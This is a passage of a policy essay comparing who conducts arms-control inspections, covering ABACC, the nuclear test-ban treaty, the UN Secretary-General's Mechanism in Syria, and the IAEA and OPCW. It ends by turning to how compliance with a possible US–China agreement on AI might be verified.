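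Using part-time inspectors gives ABACC expertise that it could not afford to keep on its staff. At the time of Marzo's talk, it tried to pair a safeguards specialist with someone who ran or designed similar plants. The specialist checked the books and measurements, while the other inspector was more likely to notice undeclared changes to the equipment. One drawback is that an engineer from one country's enrichment plant may learn commercial secrets at the other's. Inspectors may also be lenient because colleagues from the plants they visit will later inspect theirs. Marzo thought inspectors had a strong reason to be careful, because a neighbour with a secret bomb would endanger their own country.

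ABACC keeps the dates of surprise inspections secret by having staff from one country organize inspections in the other. Marzo explained how this worked at a Brazilian enrichment plant on a naval base. His Argentine counterpart in the secretariat would tell him that an inspection was likely within four weeks, then organize it without telling him the date. Argentine inspectors needed no visa, and the plant's operator could delay them by at most two hours. In 2024 ABACC made 17 unannounced inspections, 15 of them in Brazil.

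### When an operator refuses

ABACC's inspectors give their report to the secretariat, which tells the national authorities its conclusions. If the secretariat can't resolve a discrepancy, it reports the problem to the Commission, which has two members from each country. The Commission informs the government concerned and, if that government has broken the agreement, tells both governments. According to *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021), the government at fault must then remedy the situation.

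Marzo gave his Israeli audience one example of how this worked. An operator refused to give inspectors some information, so they told the secretariat that they could not reach a conclusion about the plant. The Secretary faxed the Commission's members, one of whom worked for the foreign ministry of the country concerned. The matter quickly went from him to the foreign minister and then to the president, who ordered the operator's superiors to cooperate. ABACC had the information within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, where the secretariat might have to wait three months for a Board meeting.

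The example shows that a small system can act quickly when a president wants it to, but not what would have happened if a president had ordered the refusal. The Commission, like the armistice commission in Korea, has equal numbers of members from each side, so neither country can outvote the other. Marzo acknowledged that he didn't know how the system would work if relations deteriorated.

Some of ABACC's access also depends on goodwill. Argentina had no duty to tell ABACC about an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, but ABACC's inspectors visited it to confirm that work had stopped. Marzo could not name any article that let him investigate suspicions reported in the press, but he was sure the governments would agree if he had a good reason. Inspectors dealing with a hostile government would want a written right to investigate such reports.

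### Two agencies at the same plant

Argentina and Brazil wanted other countries to believe ABACC's results, so they also accepted IAEA inspections. The two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement in December 1991 that took effect in March 1994. It requires the agencies to reach independent conclusions but avoid unnecessary duplication, aims that Marzo called conflicting. The IAEA can't reach an independent conclusion by simply accepting ABACC's measurements, but repeating all of them would duplicate the work.

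In the early years, ABACC and the IAEA mostly duplicated each other's work. Marzo complained that five or six inspectors would arrive at a very small laboratory with only a few kilograms of nuclear material, and each agency would put its own seal on the same container. The IAEA's inspectors brought their own radiation analysers from Vienna and used ABACC's only when theirs broke. Marzo attributed this reluctance to the IAEA's difficult relations with Euratom, the European agency with its own nuclear inspectors.

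Cooperation later became much closer. By 2021, according to Marzo and colleagues, the agencies had agreed on about forty sets of procedures for using equipment jointly. They carry out joint inspections, which ABACC's inspectors coordinate, and use the same software to audit a plant's records. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. The agencies still meet every year, most recently in Rio de Janeiro in November 2026. The IAEA still makes its own measurements, and the agreement allows it to verify ABACC's findings.

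This arrangement deals with the main weakness of inspection by friends: a sceptical third state may suspect them of protecting each other. If ABACC overlooked a diversion, the IAEA might detect it, and the IAEA's Board could find against either country without the Commission's consent. The arrangement is less effective against undeclared work. Marzo said in 1996 that if the IAEA asked to visit a factory making centrifuges, it would be refused. Costa, in a study of the two countries' nuclear diplomacy from 1995 to 2008, notes that both rejected the Additional Protocol, which covers such factories. Marzo argued that secret work was unlikely anyway, because few people in the two countries knew how to do it and nearly all of them were involved with ABACC. That offers some reassurance, but it depends on specialists reporting their colleagues.

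### The test-ban treaty's sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left out. Andemicael explains that it relies mostly on technical monitoring and treats inspections as a last resort. The planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to Vienna, where the treaty organization's staff analyse it and share the raw data and results with governments. The treaty leaves it to states, rather than the staff, to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

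Governments own and run the test-ban treaty's monitoring stations on their own territory, much as the Soviet Union wanted in 1958. The stations digitally sign their data, which makes it much easier to detect the tampering that the West feared at the time. A government can still switch a station off. In August 2019 several Russian stations stopped transmitting soon after an explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia released radiation. Russia said that supplying the data was voluntary, which is true as long as the treaty is not in force.

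### Thirty votes for an inspection

If the treaty were in force, a state that suspected a nuclear test could request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. It could base the request on the network's data, on information from its own satellites and other equipment, or on both. In one respect, this would be easier than requesting an OPCW challenge inspection, because the state might not have to reveal its own intelligence.

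The Executive Council would have 96 hours from receiving the request to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour. At the OPCW members vote to stop an inspection, not to start one, so abstentions help the accuser there but would help the accused under the test-ban treaty:

- At the OPCW, 11 of the 41 members who don't vote against an inspection are enough to let it go ahead.
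- Under the test-ban treaty, 22 of the 51 members who don't vote for an inspection are enough to prevent it.

The test-ban treaty's negotiators chose the rule that protects better against frivolous requests. It also gives a powerful state more opportunity to escape inspection by persuading its trading partners to abstain, which they can do without defending its conduct.

After a vote in favour, the inspected state could not refuse the inspection. The Director-General would choose up to 40 inspectors from a list of people proposed by states and the secretariat. A state could object to names on the list in advance, and nationals of the accusing and accused states could not join the team. The accusing state could ask to send an observer, as at the OPCW, and the inspected state could refuse. Because it would draw inspectors from a list, the organization would not need a large permanent staff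 for inspections that it might need only once in several years, but its inspectors would have much less practice than the IAEA's.

The team would have to arrive within six days of the request because the evidence disappears. An underground explosion produces radioactive gases that may slowly leak to the surface. One of them, xenon-133, has a half-life of about 5.2 days, the time in which half of it decays. Another, argon-37, has a half-life of 35 days. After 60 days, the normal limit for an inspection, the remaining shares would be:

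- xenon-133: 0.5^(60 ÷ 5.2) = about 0.03 percent
- argon-37: 0.5^(60 ÷ 35) = about 30 percent

A team that arrived late would therefore have to rely mainly on argon and visible signs such as craters or drilling equipment. The small aftershocks that can help inspectors find the exact site of an explosion also become less frequent within weeks.

### A treaty that is not in force

No state can request any of this yet. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which brought the number of missing ratifications to nine. Findlay notes that the organization nevertheless has a provisional secretariat and a sophisticated monitoring network, which often work much like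 those of a fully established body.

The treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but there was no Executive Council to send inspectors. The lack of inspections made little difference, since North Korea announced the tests itself. It mattered more in May 2019, when the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out very low-yield nuclear tests, which Russia denied. Explosions that small may not show up clearly on the network, so an inspection might have been the only way to give other countries independent evidence.

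Test-ban treaty inspectors have worked only in exercises. In one of the largest, in Jordan in 2014, they spent several weeks searching an area near the Dead Sea for signs of a fictional country's nuclear test, with about 150 tonnes of equipment. The exercise tested the methods and transport, but it could not test whether 30 governments would vote to inspect a nuclear power or whether that power would let the team in.

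### The Secretary-General's list

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism has no permanent inspectors and no treaty of its own. Its authority comes from the General Assembly, which in 1987 asked the Secretary-General to investigate member states' reports of chemical or biological weapons use. The Security Council endorsed this the following year. States nominate experts and laboratories for a list, and when a state makes an allegation, the Secretary-General decides whether to investigate and who should go. An investigation doesn't need a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it, but the team still needs permission to enter the country.

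The practice began before the formal rules. Findlay lists a series of UN missions between 1984 and 1988 that investigated chemical attacks during the Iran–Iraq War. The first, made up of four specialists from Australia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, found that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used in Iran, but did not say by whom. The 1986 mission concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops. This did not stop the attacks, but it shows that a temporary team can name a culprit if its instructions allow it.

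The list is particularly important for biological weapons because the treaty that bans them has no inspectorate, only a support unit that had three staff when Findlay wrote in 2020. An investigation would need doctors, epidemiologists and laboratories able to distinguish an attack from a natural outbreak. Governments train the people they nominate, and Germany hosted a large field exercise for them in 2022. However, these experts have other jobs, and the Iran–Iraq missions and the later one in Syria all dealt with chemical weapons. It is therefore still largely unknown how well the list would work in a biological emergency.

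### Syria, 2013

On 19 March 2013 a chemical attack killed people at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. The Syrian government blamed rebels and asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to investigate. Britain and France then asked him to investigate other allegations, including some against the government. Ban appointed a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead a team, but Syria wanted it to look only at Khan al-Assal. Negotiations over access lasted until August.

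Sellström's team came mostly from the OPCW, with a few people from the World Health Organization. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW had no right to inspect there, but it could lend its staff to the UN. The Secretary-General's most important mission therefore depended on staff from a permanent inspectorate, an option he would not have after a biological attack.

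The team was already in Damascus when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August. Four days later the government agreed to a visit, and on 26 August snipers fired at the team's vehicles on the way there. Over the next few days, the inspectors interviewed survivors and doctors, took blood and urine samples, collected soil and examined the remains of rockets. On 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had carried sarin.

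The team was asked to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but was barred from deciding who had used them. It nevertheless published the angles at which some rockets had landed. Outside analysts used these to trace the rockets to a Syrian military base, but others objected that one of the rocket types could not have flown that far. The inspectors were better placed than almost anyone to weigh this evidence, but because they could not assign blame, the argument was left to people who had never been to Ghouta. Later investigators of other attacks in Syria were allowed to name those responsible.

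In its final report, in December, the team found evidence supporting five of the seven allegations it had examined. One of the five concerned Khan al-Assal, which the team never reached because of the fighting. A mission without a permanent mandate is at a particular disadvantage in such a case because it has to negotiate for access while the evidence deteriorates.

### Russia's objections

Russia called the September report one-sided, partly because the inspectors had not yet considered the evidence of rebel attacks that Syria said it had. The December report covered some of those allegations. The complaint about timing was understandable, but going to Ghouta first did not suggest bias, because hundreds of people had died there, a few kilometres from the team's hotel.

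Russia also has broader objections to the mechanism itself. It argues that the rules are out of date and give the Secretary-General too much discretion, and that member states should have more control over investigations. In 2020 it proposed that the General Assembly have the rules reviewed, but an Assembly committee voted the proposal down. Western governments feared that reopening the rules would weaken the Secretary-General's independence.

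Russia has a reasonable point about the list, because Western countries have nominated a large share of the experts and laboratories on it. The Secretary-General can choose a more balanced team, but only from the people governments have nominated. Russia and its allies could improve the balance by nominating more of their own experts and laboratories.

The main alternative is the Security Council, which can investigate a complaint under the biological weapons treaty. Russia tried this route in 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. Even if all ten had voted in favour, any of the three Western powers could have vetoed the investigation. The Secretary-General's Mechanism avoids the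 risk of a veto at the start, but it has no committee that must consider the team's report or decide what should follow, so a government that wants to punish a violator may still have to go to the Council.

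## Credibility, capacity and politicization compared

The table compares the cases on the five questions about who inspects, starting with the most national arrangement and ending with the most international.

| Case | Who names the inspector? | Who pays? | Who chooses the site? | Who owns the report? | Who judges compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Each Consultative Party | The sending state | The sending state | The sending state | Each state for itself |
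| New START (until 2026) | Each side, from an agreed list | The inspecting side for travel, the host for local costs | The inspecting side, from listed sites | Both governments | Each side for itself |
| Vienna Document | Each inspecting state | The inspecting state for travel, the host for local costs | The inspecting state, within quotas | The inspecting state, which sends it to all members | Each state for itself |
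| ABACC | Two governments nominate, a joint commission appoints | Governments pay salaries, ABACC pays for travel | ABACC's secretariat | ABACC | The joint commission and, separately, the IAEA's Board |
| UNSCOM | Mostly governments, which lent experts | Governments paid most salaries; Iraqi money and donations covered the rest | UNSCOM | UNSCOM | The Security Council |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | States nominate, the Secretary-General picks | The UN, with outside help | The Secretary-General, after an allegation | The Secretary-General | No fixed body |
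| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | States and the secretariat propose, the Director-General picks | The organization | The accusing state, if 30 of 51 Council members agree | The organization | The member states |
| OPCW | The secretariat, but states can object | The organization | The secretariat; a member state for a challenge inspection | The organization | The Executive Council and the Conference |
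| IAEA | The secretariat, but states can refuse | The Agency, with some donations | The secretariat, under agreed rules | The Agency | The Board of Governors |
| UNMOVIC | The UN, which hired its own staff | Iraqi oil revenue | UNMOVIC | UNMOVIC | The Security Council |

Governments judge compliance in every row, either separately or in a committee. In nearly every row they can also influence who the inspectors are, by nominating or refusing people. Making the inspectors international therefore doesn't remove governments from verification. The designs differ most in who picks the site and who owns the report.

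### What a rival's word is worth

A sceptical government with no stake in a dispute has to decide how far to believe each kind of inspector. In an example with invented numbers, the government thinks before any inspection that there is a 10 percent chance a certain state is cheating. It expects a rival's observer to look very hard and to report a violation in 90 percent of cases where there is one. But the rival also wants to find a violation, so the government expects its observer to report one in 30 percent of cases where there is none. It expects an international inspectorate to be more cautious, reporting a violation in 70 percent of cases where there is one and 5 percent of cases where there is none.

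The results are easiest to see with 1,000 inspected states, of which 100 are cheating and 900 are complying:

| | Rival's observer | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating states accused | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Complying states accused | 270 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance of cheating after an accusation | 90 ÷ 360 = 25% | 70 ÷ 115 = about 61% |
| Chance of cheating after a clean report | 10 ÷ 640 = about 1.6% | 30 ÷ 885 = about 3.4% |

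If the inspectorate accuses a state of cheating, the state is more likely than not to be cheating. If the rival makes the accusation, the odds are still three to one that the state is innocent. But a clean report from the rival is more reassuring than one from the inspectorate, because it leaves less than half the chance that the state is cheating.

The rival's hostility is useful here only because it makes the observer search harder. Its readiness to make false accusations slightly weakens its clean reports. If the inspectorate could detect more than about 86 percent of cheating states, its clean reports would be more reassuring than the rival's and its accusations more convincing. The case for using rivals as inspectors therefore depends on whether they detect more cheating than an inspectorate does.

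Political scientists have studied a similar problem with the advisers of political leaders. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies a model from Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader in a way that neutral advice cannot. A rival's clean report and a friend's accusation are both unexpected in this sense. Suppose a friendly observer reports only 30 percent of real violations but falsely accuses only 1 percent of compliant states. If the estimated chance of cheating was 10 percent, the observer's accusation would raise it to about 77 percent, while a clean report would lower it only to about 7 percent. If ABACC ever accused Argentina or Brazil of a violation, other governments should probably take it very seriously.

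A government can also compare two reports. If the rival and the inspectorate both find nothing, the chance of cheating falls to about 0.5 percent. If the rival alleges cheating but the inspectorate finds nothing, the chance is about 9.5 percent, almost unchanged. An undecided government was in roughly this position in March 2003, when the United States was certain that Iraq had banned weapons and UNMOVIC had not found them.

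These combined figures assume that the two inspectors make their mistakes independently, which they won't if both rely on the same declaration or neither knows about a hidden site. One source may also change what another is willing to say. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. In some cases the leader does best to exclude the loyal adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. Governments and inspectorates may not behave like these advisers, but the model is a reason to doubt that adding another inspector always helps.

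The Cold War gives some support to the idea that rivals accuse too readily. Chayes, who read the classified minutes of the US-Soviet commission on arms limits, found many accusations and little cooperation during Ronald Reagan's presidency. She thinks there were few violations of the treaties, and the administration's reports to Congress on Soviet non-compliance concentrated on minor technical issues.

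More serious accusations were hard for outsiders to assess. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of causing an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk through illegal weapons work, and of supplying a poison called "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia. Russia later admitted that the outbreak had a military origin, while many scientists came to believe that the yellow rain was bee droppings. But at the time a neutral government had no inspector's report on either accusation and little reason to believe one more than the other.

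### Courtesy and silence

The example assumes that a rival reports what it finds, but an Antarctic observer may be too polite to do so. The Republic of Korea's *Rethinking Antarctic Treaty inspections; patterns, uses and scopes for improvements* (2016) says that Antarctic inspections promote compliance and uphold the spirit of the treaty, unlike inspections that presume a violation. This approach makes it easier for stations to welcome observers, but an observer who adopts it is less determined than the rival in the example.

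Suppose courtesy leads the rival to report only 40 percent of actual violations and to make false accusations in 5 percent of cases without one. The chance of cheating after a clean report from the rival would then be about 6.6 percent, nearly twice the figure for the inspectorate. The rival's accusations would become more convincing, with about a 47 percent chance of being correct, but still less convincing than the inspectorate's. The rival would therefore lose its main advantage, the reliability of its clean reports.

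Showing a report to the inspected state for comment is a courtesy that can also make the report more accurate. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*, Australia gave Belarus the report on its station for comment. The OPCW likewise shows an inspected state the draft report of a challenge inspection. Station staff can correct mistakes this way, but the inspected state can also argue for milder wording.

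An Antarctic inspection report that finds nothing wrong can also be hard to interpret because observers decide for themselves what to check, so two teams with the same finding may have looked at quite different things. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting has approved inspection checklists, but several governments insisted in 2017 that these were an aid and not compulsory. Germany wanted small teams to be able to cover only selected items, and South Africa said observers didn't always use the lists properly.

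Governments sometimes also keep quiet about a violation because publicity could encourage others. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, political scientists Carnegie and Carson studied what the United States did when it learned of other countries' secret nuclear weapons programmes. They argue that a neighbour that learns of such a programme may want its own weapons for protection, and that governments further away may conclude that many states break the rules and that the penalty for doing so is small.

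In their model, a powerful state that supports the rules hides a violation only if publicity wouldn't make the violator stop and other states would probably follow its example. Otherwise it reveals the violation. They used declassified American documents to examine 13 cases from after 1967. They classify the American response as concealment in five (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990) and as publicity in the other eight.

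The clearest example is the understanding that President Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached in September 1969. The United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. The two leaders agreed to keep it secret, and American officials hoped secrecy would discourage Arab states from seeking their own weapons or Soviet protection. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The United States did publicize Brazil's programme, partly because it did not expect Argentina to respond by building a bomb.

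Once governments know that others make such deals, a national observer's silence is weaker evidence of compliance. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the possibility of concealment makes states suspect unannounced violations, and suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organization, might help. But these cases are better evidence about intelligence than about inspection. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and South Africa joined only in 1991, so four of the five countries were not breaking a treaty they had accepted. Carnegie and Carson also note that the United States had other reasons to protect Pakistan. In Antarctica, where many governments can inspect the same station and publish what they find, a deal between two of them would be less secure.

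### Evidence that nobody may see

Sometimes a government wants to expose a violation but fears revealing how it found out. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson argue that a properly equipped international organization can help by keeping the intelligence secret while analysing and acting on it. The government can then get the violation investigated without publishing an intercepted message or identifying an informant.

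According to Findlay, Hans Blix used satellite images and intelligence from member states in 1993 to persuade the IAEA Board, behind closed doors, to find North Korea in non-compliance. The Agency had never used such material in this way before. Later the secretariat felt obliged to examine information from Israel about Iran's past nuclear work.

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates, but critical to effective verification. Sharing also limits an inspectorate's ability to convince a sceptical state. If the state can't see the evidence, it has to trust that the inspectors have tested it, and a government that supplies intelligence may choose what to pass on. The inspectorate's finding is most persuasive when its staff use the intelligence only to decide where to look and can then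 publish what they find.

### Who can afford to inspect

A national inspection costs far more than the observers' salaries. According to the Republic of Korea, an inspection in Antarctica takes from a week to a few months, usually involves at least three people, and requires a lot of ship and aircraft coordination. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* reports that Australia used an air force C-17 transport, smaller aircraft and its own ice runway for one inspection.

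Even well-equipped states need help with inspections in Antarctica. Jackson and Maggs, two Australian Antarctic Division officials, explain in *Treaty inspections* that Australia had found it difficult to contribute because its stations were far from the areas where most countries had theirs. According to the division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*, the Australian team of January 2020 travelled through the American station at McMurdo and received support at an Italian station. Accepting such help may make it harder to criticize the host.

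The Republic of Korea counted 52 Antarctic inspections up to the end of the 2014–15 season, about one a year since the first in 1963. Three countries had carried out the most. Observers went mainly where travel was easiest, most often to the Antarctic Peninsula and then to Dronning Maud Land, which is further away but has good air links. They returned to the same places so often that it was becoming hard to say anything new about them.

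The IAEA carried out 3,000 verification activities in 2024, which gave it much better coverage than Antarctic observers have, although its inspectors could almost never move through a site as freely as those observers can. Permanent inspectorates do not always cover sites evenly, and most civilian chemical plants in the OPCW's largest category will probably go decades before an inspector visits.

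Sharing the cost also gives small countries access to analysis they couldn't do themselves. Findlay reports that most members of the test-ban organization choose not to receive all its monitoring data because they can't process it. They rely on the secretariat, which does nearly all the analysis together with a few technically advanced states. But this means few governments can notice if the secretariat makes a mistake.

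Some tasks require more than money and training. In Iraq, the IAEA used inspectors from the nuclear powers so that staff from other countries would not learn how to make nuclear weapons. Britain worked with both the United States and Norway on ways to verify the dismantling of warheads, and the conference report *WMD Verification* (2014) describes an "enormous learning curve" in the work with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. So the people best able to inspect warheads mostly come from countries that would be under inspection. This helps explain why the United States and Russia used their own teams for so long.

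From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system that would have let the Agency monitor nuclear material from dismantled weapons without learning its secret properties. The work produced useful technology and part of a legal framework, but the two countries never put the system into operation.

### The free-rider problem

When a state inspects at its own expense and publishes the report, every other state can read it for free. Each government therefore has a reason to leave inspections to others, which economists call the free-rider problem.

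Suppose, again with invented figures, that an Antarctic inspection costs $3 million and the reassurance it provides is worth $500,000 to each of the 29 Consultative Parties. The total benefit would be $14.5 million, well above the cost. But a state that paid for the inspection alone would lose $2.5 million, and if every state reasoned this way, none would inspect. If all 29 shared the cost equally, each would pay about $100,000, for a net gain of about $400,000.

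States inspect in Antarctica because the trips also serve their own interests. An inspection can show that a state is active in an area it claims, give its officials a look at a competitor's new station, or help them find an alternative runway. These private benefits sustain the inspections, but they also determine where observers go. A station that does not particularly interest any state with ships and aircraft may go decades without an inspection, even if all 29 governments would like to know more about it.

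The problem hardly arose under New START, because each side paid for inspections that it wanted for its own security and no third country could read the reports. States participating in the Vienna Document receive each other's reports, but strict quotas made inspections of Russia so scarce that governments had reason to compete for them.

Findlay sees international organizations as an attempt to solve collective problems of this kind. On paper, they can make every member contribute, but a member can still benefit from inspection while paying late or not at all. This can do a lot of damage when that member owes a large share of the budget. When the OPCW ran short of money in 2026, largely because of unpaid American dues, it had to pause its operations everywhere. By contrast, Australia and Britain could continue inspecting in Antarctica if the United States stopped.

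The Republic of Korea proposed a more collective arrangement for Antarctica, in which some states might contribute transport and others experts. Its paper prompted the governments' review of 2016 and 2017, which did not produce a common budget. Joint inspections spread the cost somewhat, but they still depend on one or two states with the means to organize them.

### Experience that walks out of the door

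An inspectorate should also be better at building up experience, since inspecting is its full-time job, but much of that experience leaves with the staff. Findlay criticizes the seven-year limit on employment at the IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban organization. The OPCW enforces it rigidly, while the other two can rehire people after a year's break, and the limit then starts again. Governments that know a subject well can take advantage of an organization that has lost its expertise in it.

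He has also found that the IAEA doesn't properly debrief departing staff, and that experts on loan from governments sometimes leave without a handover. A generation of its inspectors was approaching retirement when he wrote in 2020.

Long service has drawbacks too. According to Findlay, the IAEA's inspectors had come to value completing checklists over curiosity, and concentrated entirely on declared sites even though their mandate was wider. He blames this culture for the Agency's failure to notice Iraq's secret programme. The legal limits on access probably mattered as much, but curious inspectors would have had more reason to ask for access.

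National teams can include people with current experience of running a polar station or a missile base. Whether the teams retain what they learn depends mostly on how often they carry out inspections. Under New START, American teams could inspect Russian sites up to 18 times a year, which gave them regular practice. But an official who joined an American inspection of Antarctica in 2020 had to wait six years for the next one.

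### Where politics gets in

Politics affects national observation mainly through the choice of which sites to inspect. The State Department, which CSIS says is responsible for American inspections in Antarctica, included a Chinese station in its 2020 and 2026 tours. In 2020 it had a good technical reason, because China was building the station and had stopped filing its yearly declarations, but it also had a political reason. Nobody can require a government to say which reason counted more, or to explain why it left out another station.

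This bias is at least easy to see, because everyone knows which government sent the observer. A state that distrusts the report can send its own team if it has the transport.

Politics can affect an inspectorate's staff before any inspection begins. Iran withdrew its consent for experienced inspectors during a dispute with Western governments. Findlay mentions a former Iraqi weapons scientist's claim that Saddam Hussein's government tried to place its own people in the IAEA secretariat to spy on the agency's inspections. The claim comes from a single memoir, but the method is obvious, because every member state can nominate candidates for jobs.

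Funding can also politicize an inspectorate. Governments often make voluntary contributions for work they particularly want done. These may fill real gaps, but other members can suspect the donor of buying influence over the organization's priorities. An inspectorate also needs to keep at least some of each major power's confidence, as Bustani's dismissal showed. A wider range of donors makes it less dependent on any one of them.

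Votes on the IAEA's Board are the most openly political part of the process. India had usually been lenient towards Iran, but it began voting against Iran in 2005, while it was seeking a nuclear agreement with the United States. According to Findlay, many Indian analysts linked the votes to the agreement. The evidence may have justified India's vote, but India had a strong reason to cast it regardless. Findlay also points out that India, Pakistan and Israel can sit on the Board and judge whether other states have met their obligations under the NPT, which none of the three has joined.

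National parliaments can weaken an inspectorate too. When the US Senate considered the Chemical Weapons Convention, Senator Jesse Helms insisted on 28 conditions. They included a right to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty doesn't allow, and a ban on taking samples out of the country. Chayes calls the sample ban a major problem and warns that other states can copy such exceptions. If an inspected state tests all the samples at home, it is harder for anyone else to trust the results.

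### Findlay's division of labour

Findlay thinks politics is an unavoidable and proper part of verification, but he wants to confine it to the governing bodies and keep it out of the secretariats. Governments would argue about what a violation means and how to respond, using evidence from officials they had not pressured.

One reason he gives is that decisions about compliance affect national security, so governments won't leave them to officials. He adds that a committee where every member has a say but no veto gives governments an orderly way to disagree. The accused state can also defend itself there, which makes the decision look fairer. He compares the process to an impeachment, which uses the language of a court although politicians decide the result.

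The secretariat is useful to all the members only as long as they trust its findings, and they will stop trusting them if it takes sides. Findlay describes a bargain in which officials respect the members' sovereignty and act impartially, and in return are largely free to hire staff, draft budgets and run inspections.

Governments can accept the evidence and then block the consequences. An organization's own penalties, such as suspending a state's vote, are usually weak. Expelling the state can make matters worse by reducing the organization's influence over it. Serious cases go to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. Findlay notes that the Council sometimes sends the problem back to the secretariat with a request for more verification, because its members disagree or want more time for diplomacy.

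Some experts have proposed automatic penalties to prevent this. Findlay replies that every case is different, and that governments may be less willing to find a state guilty if a severe penalty must follow. He also points to the bitter dispute over the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. These are good arguments against automatic penalties, but they don't make the veto less of a problem.

National observation wouldn't solve the enforcement problem either. In Antarctica, no committee can block an observer's report, but there is also no committee that can impose a joint penalty based on it. When Russia stopped New START inspections, the United States was able to retaliate on its own, but Russia still didn't let the inspectors back in. The separation that Findlay recommends at least protects the evidence from a vote on the consequences. For example, Russia's veto ended one investigation in Syria,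 but the findings already published could not be withdrawn, and other investigators later added to them.

The separation is less clear in practice than in principle. Officials have to decide which suspicions to report and when, and Findlay acknowledges that they have the most influence when making these decisions. He also admires "crafty" leaders. He praises Blix for using the failure in Iraq to win stronger inspection powers, and suggests that a later Director General, Yukiya Amano, gave priority to cancer treatment in developing countries partly to build support for the Agency.

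Such leaders are engaged in politics, but they can keep it out of their findings if they bargain only over budgets and powers, not over what the samples show. *WMD Verification* draws the line between politics and findings differently. It treats naming those responsible for an attack as a political decision and suggests that a court might handle it. But whether a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder is a question of fact, even if the answer has political consequences. Investigators who have the evidence should normally be allowed to answer it.

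### What ten cases can't settle

Findlay calls the universe of cases "tiny", and he was writing mainly about three permanent organizations. Adding the others gives the table ten rows, but some are based on very little experience. Nobody has used the OPCW's challenge inspections or the test-ban treaty's inspections except in exercises. Several of the best-documented disputes concern only Iraq, Iran and Syria, whose governments had unusually bad relations with the West.

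The inspectors were also looking for very different things. An open inspection by a small national team may be enough to find a missile base in Antarctica, which would be hard to hide, but may be useless for finding a few litres of nerve agent. The long peaceful record of Antarctic inspection is therefore little evidence of how national observers would perform where states had more to gain from cheating and better ways to hide it.

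Governments chose these systems to suit their political situations, which makes it hard to tell what the systems themselves achieved. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other after a decade of improving relations, so good relations may explain both ABACC's design and its lack of serious disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other because neither would have trusted anyone else to do it. Since governments tend to give the hardest cases to international inspectors, an inspectorate may look more politicized than a national system even if its staff are more impartial.

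Chayes observes that UNMOVIC was more accurate than American intelligence just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. UNMOVIC's inspectors were inside Iraq and the American analysts mostly were not, so the comparison favours inspectors over distant intelligence. It does not show that international inspectors are better than national ones. The Iraq Survey Group, a national team led by the United States, reached much the same conclusions as UNMOVIC once it could search the country.

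The closest thing to a fair comparison is in Argentina and Brazil, where ABACC's inspectors and the IAEA's have been checking the same plants since 1994. They measure the same material and often use the same equipment. However, neither agency has reported a diversion there, so nobody knows which would have noticed one first.

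## Who would inspect under an agreement on AI

The United States and China lead the world in AI, so an agreement to limit it would have to work between two rivals, as the nuclear treaties did. No such agreement exists yet. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many ways to verify compliance with one, and in November 2025 a group of them published a full draft treaty. Most of these researchers have written far more about instruments than about who would send the inspectors.

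### What inspectors would check

An agreement could cover the chips in data centres, large training runs, finished models or military uses.

Chips are the easiest to inspect. Companies train leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, have serial numbers and fill buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count them much as they count missiles.

A training run is harder to check because a rack of chips that is training a new model looks the same as one that is answering customers' questions. During the run, the chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A treaty could limit how many arithmetic operations a run may use, but inspectors would need measurements or records to check that limit.

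Governments could also agree to let outsiders test finished models, for example to find out how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The testers would need access to the model and the skill to design good tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even perfect tests would miss an undeclared model.

Military uses of AI are probably the hardest to check. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military purpose, so counting chips would not help much. Limits on AI in nuclear arsenals, which the United States, Russia and China have considered, would apply to software and procedures inside command posts, where no government is likely to admit foreign inspectors.

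For large-scale AI, Baker and colleagues break verification down into four claims that somebody has to check:

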